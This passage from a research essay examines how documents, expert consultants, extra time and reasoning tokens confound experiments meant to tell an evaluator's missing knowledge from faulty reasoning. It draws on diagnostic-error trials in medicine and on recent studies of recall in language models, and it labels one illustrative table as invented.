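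Even the quotations gave evaluators more than facts, because the fact-checker had already chosen the relevant passages. That selection might explain why the quotations helped and raw search results did not, although the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. The quotations were also guaranteed to be word for word from web pages, unlike the citations in an ordinary chatbot's answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser, and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible.

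Raters without the fact-checker could still search the web themselves. The quotations may therefore have given the other raters facts that they would otherwise have had to find, or would have failed to find. Every form of help also made raters slower, so the extra time may also have caused the improvement.

The improvement may not be reliable. Of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, it was the only one to reach statistical significance, at p = 0.023, and one p-value that low among nine would not be very surprising even if no form of help worked. In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice and scored 74.1% on these sentences without help. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, while the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The harm from verdicts looks better supported than the improvement.

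Jain and colleagues split the results by whether the fact-checker was right, but did not report how often raters accepted false sentences or rejected true ones. Some of the gain from quotations could therefore come from a change in raters' threshold for accepting a sentence. If most of the 280 sentences were accurate, for example, raters would have scored higher just by accepting more of them.

### Asking an expert

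An expert consultant is a third form of reference material, alongside documents and search tools. A colleague who knows the library can save the reviewer from having to find the right page, but she still has to decide what to ask him and how far to trust his reply. If she asks "Does this look right to you?", he may tell her that the setting is in seconds and the library expects milliseconds. She will then catch the error, but he will have supplied both the fact and the inference.

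The AI judge in *EduPanel* gave this kind of advice about a video on meiosis whose narrator places DNA replication in prophase I. The judge pointed out that replication happens earlier, in the S phase of interphase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one had commented on lacking the knowledge to judge it. The problem seems to be a knowledge deficit, but the judge supplied the missing fact and the conclusion together. If an expert lowered her score after reading the comment, we could not tell whether she had understood the problem or taken the judge's word for it.

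Asking good questions is itself a skill. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four difficult questions using the chatbot GPT-3.5, without access to the web. The chatbot's initial answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions. Participants still reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, and only one of them reported having known it beforehand. In 40 of the 72 cases, they had noticed the chatbot contradicting itself or had combined its replies to different questions they asked. In another 20, the chatbot gave the correct answer during the conversation.

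The 40 successes are hard to classify as either knowledge of the subject or reasoning about it. Someone can learn that a chatbot is unreliable on contract law by asking it the same question twice and getting different answers, without learning much contract law. A person who is better at questioning would catch more errors with the same chatbot, and an experimenter might mistake that skill for better legal reasoning.

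Half the participants first read arguments from the chatbot for both possible answers. They moved less towards its initial answer than the others did, and were right more often when that answer was wrong. The difference in overall accuracy, 73% against 69%, was not statistically significant. The chatbot alone scored 75%.

An evaluator's trust in a consultant also depends on more than the consultant's knowledge. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and others in which people judged the arguments of AI consultants randomly assigned to defend the right or wrong answer. The judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. People can also trust a consultant too little, which is one suggested reason physicians with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

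A consultant can improve results without the evaluator checking its reasoning. In an experiment by Bowman and others in 2022, people working with a language model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had shorter conversations with the model (4.5 turns on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly). They suggest that some participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not, which would be enough to raise the team's score. The correlation is only suggestive, since people presumably also ask more about questions they find hard.

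Restricting the consultant to factual answers is one way to stop evaluators from borrowing an inference, and it seems worth doing. The reviewer could ask which unit `client.get` uses, but not whether the code is correct. An experimenter could also write the answers in advance to reduce the influence of the consultant's tone and personality. The participants who talked to GPT-3.5 received similar advice in their instructions, where they read that some people had asked for specific facts first and felt that this kept them from being swayed by a false answer. This was only a recommendation, so participants could still put the whole question to the chatbot.

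A rule that experts may answer only factual questions is hard to enforce, because a factual question can contain most of the inference. A reviewer might ask about a library function, "If I pass 30, will it wait 30 seconds?" The truthful answer, "No, 30 milliseconds", nearly reveals the error. Even under this rule, a reviewer who has consulted an expert may trust that the code has been properly checked, and approve other parts of it that she never asked about.

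As with documentation, she also has to suspect there is something to ask about. The experimenter could have the consultant mention the unit to every reviewer, but that would also tell them that the unit matters, which some would not have worked out themselves.

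## How extra time lets people recall and look up facts

Unlike documentation or an expert, extra time doesn't directly give a reviewer new facts, but she may still remember or learn some in the added minutes. It may therefore be a less clean test than it appears.

### What a reviewer can do with another half hour

With extra time, she could keep tracing the value from `fetch_order` back to the settings file, as the experimenter intends. She could also look at `client.get` until she remembers a bug from three years ago, when someone passed seconds to a library that took milliseconds. She could reread the code and notice the comment "seconds", which she skimmed over the first time, or look up the unit if she has a browser. She could reconsider a verdict she has already reached and become more or less willing to object without discovering anything new. Or she could decide after eight minutes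 that the code is fine and stop. The rest of the time then has no effect, as probably happened with most of the closed-book physicians in the UpToDate trial.

The following results for two groups working without reference material are invented. A reviewer detects the error if she remembers the unit and completes the trace.

| Group and time limit | Have the unit in mind | Complete the trace, among those who do | Detect the error |
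|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to remember, 10 minutes | 38% | 80% | 30% |
| Slow to remember, 40 minutes | 59% | 80% | 47% |
| Slow to trace, 10 minutes | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Slow to trace, 40 minutes | 60% | 79% | 47% |

Extra time raises detection by 17 points in both groups. In the first group, reviewers trace no better than before, and the whole gain comes from those who remember the unit late. An experimenter who records only verdicts cannot tell the two groups apart. She could quiz everyone on the unit after ten minutes, but doing so would also reveal to them that the unit matters.

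### Facts that come back slowly

A fact can be available, meaning that it is somewhere in memory, without being accessible quickly enough to use. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, asked 32 undergraduates general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of Australia, until each had missed 21. The students then took a four-way multiple-choice test on nine of the questions they had missed and got 49% right, against 25% for guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they did not recognise the answer, they recognised about a third of the answers that they had failed to produce. (The true share may be lower, since they could sometimes rule out the wrong options instead.)

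Some of these facts come back if people keep trying. Bousfield and Sedgewick (1944), in *An Analysis of Sequences of Restricted Associative Responses*, asked people to list as many members of a category as they could and plotted the running total against time. Items came quickly at first and then more and more slowly, roughly following the curve

N(t) = N∞ (1 − e^(−kt)).

Here N∞ is the number of items a person would eventually produce, and k is the rate at which she approaches that number. If she would eventually name 40 animals and k is 0.2 per minute, she names about 25 in the first five minutes and about 35 in ten. She would therefore score about ten animals higher on a test with the longer limit, even though she learned nothing new about animals in the extra five minutes.

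People also recover items on a second attempt. In *Hypermnesia for Pictures* (1974), Erdelyi and Becker showed people pictures and words, then had them recall the items several times without seeing them again. People recalled more pictures from one attempt to the next, but not more words. Nelson and colleagues suggest that an item may come back because it was close to the threshold of recall and its strength in memory varies. A reviewer who can't recall the unit might remember it after checking another function and returning to `fetch_order`.

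How long people search depends on what they think they know. When the students in the 1984 study left a question blank, they had generally searched longer if they felt they knew the answer. When they gave a wrong answer, this relationship was absent or reversed. If reviewers behave the same way, extra time is most likely to help one who cannot recall the unit but senses that she once knew it, and least likely to help one who is sure of the wrong unit.

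### Ceilings and rates

Memory researchers can measure how performance grows with time instead of comparing two time limits. In the speed–accuracy method, which Wickelgren described in *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff and Information Processing Dynamics* (1977), participants do not choose when to answer. The experimenter gives a signal after a delay that varies from trial to trial, and they must answer at once. Discrimination, d′, typically stays at zero for a moment, climbs steeply and then levels off:

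d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t greater than δ.

The delay before performance rises above chance is δ, the rate of the climb is β, and the ceiling is λ.

Suppose two teams of reviewers each need two minutes to read the code before they can judge it. The first team's d′ approaches a ceiling of 2.0 at a rate of 0.05 per minute, and the second team's approaches a ceiling of 1.0 at a rate of 0.135. With a ten-minute limit, both teams have a d′ of about 0.66 and look equally good. With forty minutes, the first team reaches 1.70 and the second only 0.99. More time would still help the first team a little but would barely help the second.

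It is useful to know the highest accuracy reviewers reach with extra time (the ceiling) and how quickly they approach it (the rate), but neither isolates reasoning. Researchers who study recognition memory usually treat the ceiling as a measure of how much is in memory, which is closer to knowledge. In a code review, the ceiling would depend on everything reviewers can eventually remember, infer or look up. If a training course raised it, reviewers might have learned the unit or picked up the habit of tracing values. The rate is equally ambiguous, because quick recall and quick tracing would both increase it.

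The method would also be awkward to apply to reviews. In the classic experiments, participants make hundreds of decisions that each take a second or two. Nobody can review the same function afresh under limits of ten, twenty and forty minutes, so an experimenter would need different reviewers, or different but equally difficult errors, for each limit.

### Trials of fast and slow diagnosis

Medical researchers have run several trials comparing fast and slow diagnosis of written cases by doctors. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 cases to Canadian residents, who are doctors in specialist training. They told 96 residents in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 residents in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 20 seconds longer per case but was no more accurate. Because the groups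 took part in different years, the researchers had not assigned the instructions at random. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, randomised 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions and also found no effect on accuracy.

Alqahtani's doctoral thesis on time pressure among residents in Saudi Arabia reports three trials with eight cases each. After every case, the computer showed residents in the pressure group one bar for the work left and another for the time left, which always made the residents seem behind. In the first trial, the bars hardly made residents work faster, so we can learn little about time from its null result. The second trial added written warnings to speed up, and Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues published it separately in 2016 as *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* The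 third used the same method and appeared in 2018 as *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*.

| Trial | Participants | Seconds per case, fast and slow groups | Accuracy, fast and slow groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues, 2014 | 204 residents | 69 and 89 | 44.5% and 45.0% |
| Monteiro and colleagues, 2015 | 152 residents, 46 emergency physicians | 55 and 73 | No effect |
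| Alqahtani, first trial | 37 residents | 144 and 156 | 53% and 54% |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, 2016 | 42 residents | 96 and 152 | 33% and 51% |
| *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance*, 2018 | 75 residents | 86 and 182 | 44% and 53% |

(The figures for Alqahtani's first trial are averages of its easy and difficult cases. The accuracy scores in all three of Alqahtani's trials include half marks for partly correct diagnoses.)

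Accuracy fell only in the two trials with the largest time differences, so a difference of 20 seconds may be too small to matter. But the number of seconds may not be the whole explanation. The hurried residents in the 2018 trial took 86 seconds per case, about as long as Norman and colleagues' careful group, though the cases differed and the comparison is loose. The hurried residents in the 2016 trial had no real deadline. They could have spent ten minutes on a case if they had ignored the warnings, so the researchers had changed what residents believed about their time as well as how much they used.

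Alqahtani and colleagues offer two further explanations for why their result differed from the earlier ones, based on analyses they ran after seeing the data. In the four hardest cases alone, the effect on accuracy was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). They say it disappeared, but it still accounted for 8% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% for all eight cases. The more experienced half of the residents showed no sign of an effect (p = 0.65), but that comparison involved only about twenty people. The researchers propose that time matters when a case is neither obvious nor beyond the doctor's knowledge. This is plausible and would presumably also hold for code reviewers, but the evidence is weak.

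The instructions in the 2018 trial forbade residents to consult any resources, so the slower group's nine-point advantage cannot have come from reference material. Residents with more time could certainly have remembered more, so the advantage could have come from slow recall as well as from further reasoning.

There is some evidence that the two groups differed in recall. After the residents had diagnosed all the cases, the researchers showed them the opening lines of each and asked which other diagnoses they had considered. The hurried group listed an average of 0.37 plausible alternatives per case, and the other group listed 0.51. Doctors often recall a possible diagnosis before they check it against the patient's symptoms, so the hurried residents may have recalled fewer. But people who spent twice as long on a case may also find it easier to remember afterwards what they had considered.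 The researchers could not test whether recalling fewer alternatives caused the wrong diagnoses, because the residents listed alternatives only after giving their answers.

### Is slow recall a knowledge deficit?

Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* that knowledge deficits contribute significantly to diagnostic errors and that teaching doctors to recognise their biases does not reduce these errors. They base part of their case on the trials of fast diagnosis. They reason that hurrying doctors should produce more errors if errors come from hasty intuitions that slower analysis would correct, but should make little difference if errors come from missing knowledge.

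The trials in 2014 and 2015 fit the second prediction. So does the difference between the two kinds of doctor in the 2015 trial. The emergency physicians were right 71% of the time and the residents 43%, even though the physicians spent less time on each case (54 seconds against 65). Experience clearly mattered more than 18 seconds did, but it may have improved the physicians' reasoning about patients as well as their knowledge.

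The 2016 trial is evidence on the other side. Norman and colleagues reply that its time pressure was extreme and may have made residents anxious, which can harm diagnosis. Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede co-authored both the trial and the reply, so the two sides of the disagreement overlap. In the 2018 trial, hurried residents rated themselves as more stressed (5.8 against 4.7 on a nine-point scale). However, residents who felt more stressed did not list significantly fewer alternative diagnoses, so the study does not show that stress made them think of fewer.

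The two predictions also leave out facts that doctors know but recall slowly. A resident who needs another minute to remember a rare disease errs because the fact isn't in mind, and extra time would correct the error. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) now attributes errors to "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge" and not to faulty processing. On that wording, a gain from extra time is compatible with the knowledge explanation, because time can restore access. Speed trials that find an effect therefore can't decide between the two explanations. A null result from a well-run trial suggests only that the extra seconds didn't let those residents recall many useful facts or complete many useful inferences on those cases.

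Researchers sometimes also cite the finding that wrong diagnoses take longer than right ones. In the 2014 trial the difference was 17 seconds. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* compared 117 residents' wrong diagnoses with their own right ones and found that the wrong ones took 129 seconds and the right ones 115. Because this compares residents with themselves, the difference can't be explained by faster residents being better doctors. But residents probably spend longer on the cases they find hard, and they are also more likely to get those wrong, so the correlation does not show that extra thought is useless or harmful.

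### A second look at the same case

An experimenter can let doctors answer and then send them back to the case, instead of slowing them down from the start. In *Think Twice*, physicians who returned to difficult cases raised their accuracy from 22% to 26%. Some had instructions to look for evidence that supported their first diagnosis, some for evidence against it, some for both, and some had no instructions. Accuracy across the groups improved regardless of the kind of reflection, and the four groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

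If the gain had come mainly from a particular way of reasoning, the instructions might have mattered more. All four groups had extra minutes, another reading of the case and a second attempt at recall, any of which could explain the gain of four percentage points. However, the study may have been too small to detect modest differences between the instructions.

Doctors benefit less from a second look at a case when they have to decide for themselves how to use it. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, 47 residents diagnosed 16 cases and could then revise their answers. Norman and colleagues report that residents were more likely to revisit cases they had got wrong, but changed only 8% of their wrong diagnoses.

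An exercise meant to lengthen deliberation may not do so. The medical students in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* had the same total time whether their reflection exercise was short or long, so those with the short exercise could have spent the spare minutes thinking about the cases anyway. Those with the long exercise were supposed to give six alternative diagnoses but gave three on average, perhaps because they ran out of time or could not think of more. The lack of effect on accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what extra time per case would have done.

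Norman and colleagues classify structured reflection as a knowledge-based remedy because it prompts doctors to find and reorganise what they know. But doctors also go back over the evidence, which another researcher could just as well call a remedy for poor reasoning. The exercise probably involves both knowledge and reasoning, and a doctor's final diagnosis does not show how much each contributed.

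### What people do differently when they are short of time

Evidence on time pressure suggests that people who expect to be short of time work differently from the start, so a ten-minute review may not resemble the first ten minutes of a forty-minute one. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), Payne, Bettman and Johnson had people choose between gambles on a computer that hid each payoff and probability until they pointed to it, so the researchers could see what they looked at and in what order. Under time pressure, people looked at each item for less time and concentrated on the information that mattered most. When the limit was severe, they also tended to compare all the gambles on one feature at a time instead of evaluating each gamble as a whole.

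Deadlines can also affect what sways people. Alqahtani cites an experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. The bias was stronger when participants had to answer quickly. A hurried reviewer might similarly approve `fetch_order` because the code looks familiar, even if she had enough time to complete the trace.

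Stress may have effects of its own. Keinan (1987), which Alqahtani also cites, found that people under threat tended to scan their options unsystematically and to answer before considering them all. If a strict deadline frightens a reviewer, she may do the same, and an experimenter could mistake the effect of fear for the effect of having less time to reason.

Doctors also say that time pressure changes how they gather information. Alqahtani interviewed 17 residents about time pressure on the wards. One said that, when pressed, he would not go back to ask a patient the same question a second or third time, even though the answer might change his view of the case. Another said that "the shorter time I have, the less differential diagnosis", meaning fewer candidate diagnoses. These are recollections, and nobody checked them against what the residents did. If they are accurate, time pressure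 on the wards leaves doctors with fewer facts about the patient, as well as less time to think about the facts they have. The written cases in the trials could not show this effect, because every resident received the same history and test results.

In the timeout review, the reviewer can also choose what to read. With ten minutes, she may decide to read only `fetch_order` and never see that the setting is in seconds. With forty minutes, she may plan to read all three files and open the settings file in minute three. The longer limit would then improve her review within the first ten minutes, because it changed her plan. An experimenter could look for this effect by comparing what the forty-minute reviewers had read by the ten-minute mark with what the ten-minute group had read.

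### Extra time with a browser

When reviewers can search the web, giving them more time also gives them more reference material. In the UpToDate trial, a question that physicians looked up took very roughly 69 seconds longer than one they didn't. At that pace, another half hour is enough for about 26 searches. Some reviewers would spend the half hour tracing the value, while one who needed the unit could look it up. The experimenter would record both as having benefited from extra time.

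Many evaluators would probably look things up if they had the chance. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents said they had wanted to consult additional resources in 63% of cases. They wanted to do so almost as often when their diagnosis was right (59%) as when it was wrong (68%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. With a browser and more time, they might have spent much of the extra time confirming diagnoses that were already correct.

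The GPQA validation and Recchia and colleagues' 20-minute searches both combined time with web access in this way. Varying the two separately, as the UpToDate trial did, solves only part of the problem, because closed-book reviewers can still use extra time to remember the unit even though they can't look it up.

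## How extra reasoning tokens help language-model evaluators recall facts

A language model looks like a better subject for the time experiment than a person. Its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights, stays fixed while it works. The experimenter can cut off its web access and have it review `fetch_order` twice with no memory of the first attempt. With many recent models, she can also switch reasoning on or off. When it is on, the model writes out some working before it answers, instead of answering at once. The words and pieces of words in that working are called reasoning tokens. The weights are the same in both runs, so if the model catches the error only with reasoning on, it seems to have had the facts already and lacked only the reasoning.

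A model, like a person, can fail to retrieve a fact that it has stored. With reasoning off, it might approve `fetch_order` even though it would give the right timeout unit if asked. With reasoning on, it might write a few sentences about how the library handles timeouts and include the word "milliseconds". The extra tokens would then have helped it recall the fact, just as an extra half hour can help a human reviewer remember an old bug.

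The amount of reasoning that models do when it is switched on also varies widely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models with reasoning on and off, and the average number of reasoning tokens per call ranged from 33 for a Claude model to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Some developers release the reasoning and non-reasoning versions as separate models with different weights, so the two versions may store different facts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, left one such pair out of its on-off comparison.

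### Questions with little to reason about

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether reasoning helps models answer plain factual questions. They ran Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, and without web search. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of difficult factual questions, and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which inserts names into templates. From EntityQuestions, they used four templates whose answers are hard to guess, asking for a product's manufacturer, a musician's label, a book's author or a person's spouse.

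They drew 100 answers to each question in each mode and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A question with 2 correct answers in 100 counts as 0.02 towards pass@1, 0.19 towards pass@10 and 1 towards pass@100. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@100 shows whether the model can reach the answer at all in a hundred attempts.

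Reasoning helped all three models on both sets of questions, and its advantage often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning only made likely answers likelier, its advantage should shrink as k grows, because the model would eventually produce those answers without it. Pass@1 matters more in practice, since an evaluator normally gives one verdict, but the results at large k are better evidence that reasoning lets a model recall facts it otherwise couldn't.

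SimpleQA-Verified also labels some questions as needing several steps or some reasoning. If reasoning helped mainly by breaking problems down, it should have helped more on these complex questions, but Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that it did. The confidence intervals for simple and complex questions overlapped, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's results on the complex ones were compatible with no gain.

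That comparison is weak. Only about a tenth of the questions need more than one step, so the estimates for complex questions are imprecise. The simple and complex questions also ask about different facts, and a complex question can gain from better recall as well as from being broken down. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would need simple and complex versions of the same question. The gain on simple questions is stronger evidence that reasoning helps recall.

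### "Let me think", repeated

Gekhman and colleagues tested what the reasoning tokens contributed by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with filler. They repeated the sentence "Let me think." until it was as long as the original reasoning, then had the model answer again.

| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Pass@1, SimpleQA-Verified | Pass@1, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0.206 | 0.457 |
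| Filler as long as the original reasoning | 0.262 | 0.554 |
| Full reasoning | 0.279 | 0.569 |

(The figures for full reasoning cover slightly fewer questions, 975 and 961.)

Filler produced about three-quarters of the gain in pass@1 on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine-tenths on EntityQuestions. On the researchers' summary measure, which gives more weight to large k, no amount of filler matched full reasoning.

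Meaningless text can help because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so every additional token gives it more computation before it has to answer. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. On single-step questions, the extra computation is more likely to help the model recall facts than to support hidden inference, because these questions leave little to infer.

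A model might also do better in reasoning mode simply because its training favoured that mode. The researchers checked this with a control in which "Let me think." appeared only once, so the model was still in reasoning mode but had far fewer tokens. It did consistently worse than with the repeated filler, which shows that the length of the filler mattered.

On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved performance until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, but performance then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. If a model reviewer misses more errors when given a very large reasoning budget, length alone may be the cause. The same problem affects controls that pad the input with irrelevant text.

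### Recalling one fact by listing others

The content of the reasoning also helped. Gekhman and colleagues had another model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning, then removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the answer. They gave the remaining facts back to Gemini-2.5-Flash, either as additional context with reasoning off or in place of its reasoning. In both cases, the facts helped much more than filler of about the same length. As context, they recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning, Gemini matched its full-reasoning performance on EntityQuestions with far fewer tokens.

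One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. It still answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. They call this factual priming, because related facts make the answer easier to retrieve. However, counting through the kings to the tenth takes a little reasoning as well as memory.

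The filter allowed an answer to appear in the list as long as no fact linked it to the question, so the list could sometimes have revealed the answer. The researchers therefore also removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The list then helped less, but still much more than filler.

| Comparison | What differs between the conditions |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning and reasoning off | The mode, the amount of computation and everything the model writes |
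| Repeated filler and reasoning off | The mode and the amount of computation |
| Repeated filler and a single "Let me think." | The amount of computation |
| Recalled facts and filler of about the same length | The facts |
| Full reasoning and repeated filler | Everything the model writes, including facts, possible answers and inferences |

The usual experiment makes only the first of these comparisons. None of the five tests for a reasoning limit alone.

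Reasoning can also introduce false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the facts were correct and 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question and found a smaller gap in the same direction. They measured this gap by the slope of a fitted line, where 1 would mean no effect, and got 0.84 and 0.86. Some of the rates come from as few as ten attempts, and random noise can also pull the slope below 1, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an evaluator that recalls the wrong unit while reasoning could reach the wrong verdict because of it.

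### Stored facts and reachable facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it cannot reach. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, with reasoning off, could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it. Two of these reversed the direction of the fact, for example by asking which band played its first show at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

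GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly, but only about 5–20% of the facts that were not stored. The same distinction applies to human memory, between availability (whether a fact is stored) and accessibility (whether it can be recalled). A knowledge deficit caused by poor accessibility can disappear when a model reasons for longer.

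The test for storage is imperfect because a passage of about 100 words may contain clues that let a model guess the fact. The test may also have missed facts stored in other forms. But the difference between 40–65% and 5–20% is large, and Calderon and colleagues reasonably attribute most of it to recall because the questions needed only one step.

Letting a model reason before it answers can improve recall and mathematics by similar amounts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced models to leave their reasoning blank and compared the results with their normal performance. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, reasoning added 13.7 percentage points on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 14.2 on MATH (competition problems). For GPT-OSS-20B, it added 14.9 points on TriviaQA and 55.0 on MATH. A 14-point gain in an evaluator's error detection could therefore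 come from better recall or better reasoning.

Ma and Hewitt also tried telling models that were already reasoning to "think step-by-step". This raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across four models and two sets of factual questions. They conclude that the cue does not help with mathematics, where accuracy fell slightly in three of the models. But GPT-5.2's mathematics accuracy rose from 90.4% to 91.6%, a larger gain than it made on either set of factual questions. The cue is therefore a poor way to improve recall without also affecting reasoning.

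Recall can improve without any reasoning text. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct factual answers given without written reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve on SimpleQA, where the models started at around 4–5%. Given 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the answers that the models got right only after training, which suggests that training mainly made stored facts easier to recall.

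This training changes the model's weights, so an experimenter cannot apply it to just a single review. But it complicates comparisons between an older model and a newer one with further training. The newer model might catch the timeout error because it recalls the unit more readily, even if it learned no new facts about the library and reasons no better.

### From answering questions to checking work

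These recall experiments all use questions that require a model to produce a fact. An evaluator often has an answer in front of it and may only need to recognise that it is wrong. Calderon and colleagues found that reversing a question made it harder for models when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from four options. An evaluator may therefore need less help with recall than these experiments suggest when an AI system's output contains a false claim. But `fetch_order` doesn't specify a unit, so its reviewer has to produce the fact without a prompt.

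In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 3,595 worked solutions in science and logic and asked them to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a model cannot do well by marking every solution as flawed. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's average score from 50.1 to 58.9 but Gemini-3.8-flash's only from 63.8 to 64.4.

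The deductive logic problems partly control for recall, because their designers excluded problems that need outside knowledge. GPT-5.5 still improved on them, from 35.2 to 43.0, which is decent evidence that reasoning tokens also help evaluators with inference. However, this result comes from a single run, and DeepSeek-v3.2 got worse, from 44.9 to 41.0.

Biology had the largest share of knowledge errors, at 43.5%, and GPT-5.5 improved there too, from 47.3 to 58.1. Four smaller Qwen3 models gained an average of only 2.9 points in biology, compared with 13.0 in physics and 12.6 in chemistry. The smaller models may have stored fewer of the biological facts, leaving less for reasoning to recover. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest model they tested failed to store 85% of the facts in their study. But the larger gain in chemistry may have another explanation, because nearly half of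 the chemistry errors were miscalculations, which written working should help to expose regardless of which facts a model has stored.

### A hundred planted errors

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. Some errors were false statements, and others were omissions, such as a missing explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

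| Model | Reasoning | Planted errors found | Total comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 56 | 278 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 60 | 421 |

With reasoning, one model found five more errors and the other found four fewer. Litvak warns that gaps of a few errors are not meaningful in a sample this small, and these could easily be due to chance.

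Both models also made many fewer comments with reasoning on. They may have become more reluctant to object, which could have made GPT-5.4 miss some of the planted errors, or they may have dropped mostly mistaken comments. We can't tell which from the totals, because Litvak did not measure false alarms and the original papers had flaws of their own. Even a clear gain would not have shown whether the models had lacked knowledge or reasoning. For example, to notice that a meta-analysis omits a necessary transformation of its data, a reviewer has to know that the transformation is necessary.

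### When reasoning hides the error

Longer reasoning can also lead an evaluator to follow the mistakes it is supposed to catch. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, compared 10-token verdicts with verdicts of up to 8,192 tokens. On one set of school-level math problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% with the longer limit. The extra errors came mainly when the judge followed a student's plausible, partly correct working to a wrong final answer. But on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, longer reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

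In other cases, reasoning makes no difference. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, sources with impossible statistics influenced four models almost as much as sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off. The models may not have recalled what makes such a statistic impossible, or they may not have checked the numbers.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested models on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a falsified version of each, made by removing a phrase or replacing important words. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 better at telling true definitions from false ones, raising d′, the signal detection measure of that ability, from about 0.8 to 1.3. The model accepted 33.2% of the correct definitions with reasoning and only 16.3% without it, while its rejection rate for false definitions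 barely changed (96.1% with reasoning and 96.2% without). A test that used only false definitions would therefore have missed the improvement. Even with reasoning, the model rejected far too many definitions, including about two-thirds of the correct ones.

The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues removed those last four words, which made the definition false. GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, accepted the shortened definition, but its explanation described a failure of the primary element. It had supplied the missing phrase from its own knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same with a definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory, that omitted where the data goes.

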